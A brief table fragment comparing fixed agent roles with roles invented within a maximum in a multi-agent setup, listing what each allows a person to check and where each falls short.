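| Roles fixed in advance | Lets a person check the whole table before the run | Tasks that need an unforeseen combination of tools |
| Roles invented within a limit | Keeps new agents inside a known maximum | A tight maximum, since it must cover every role the team might need |
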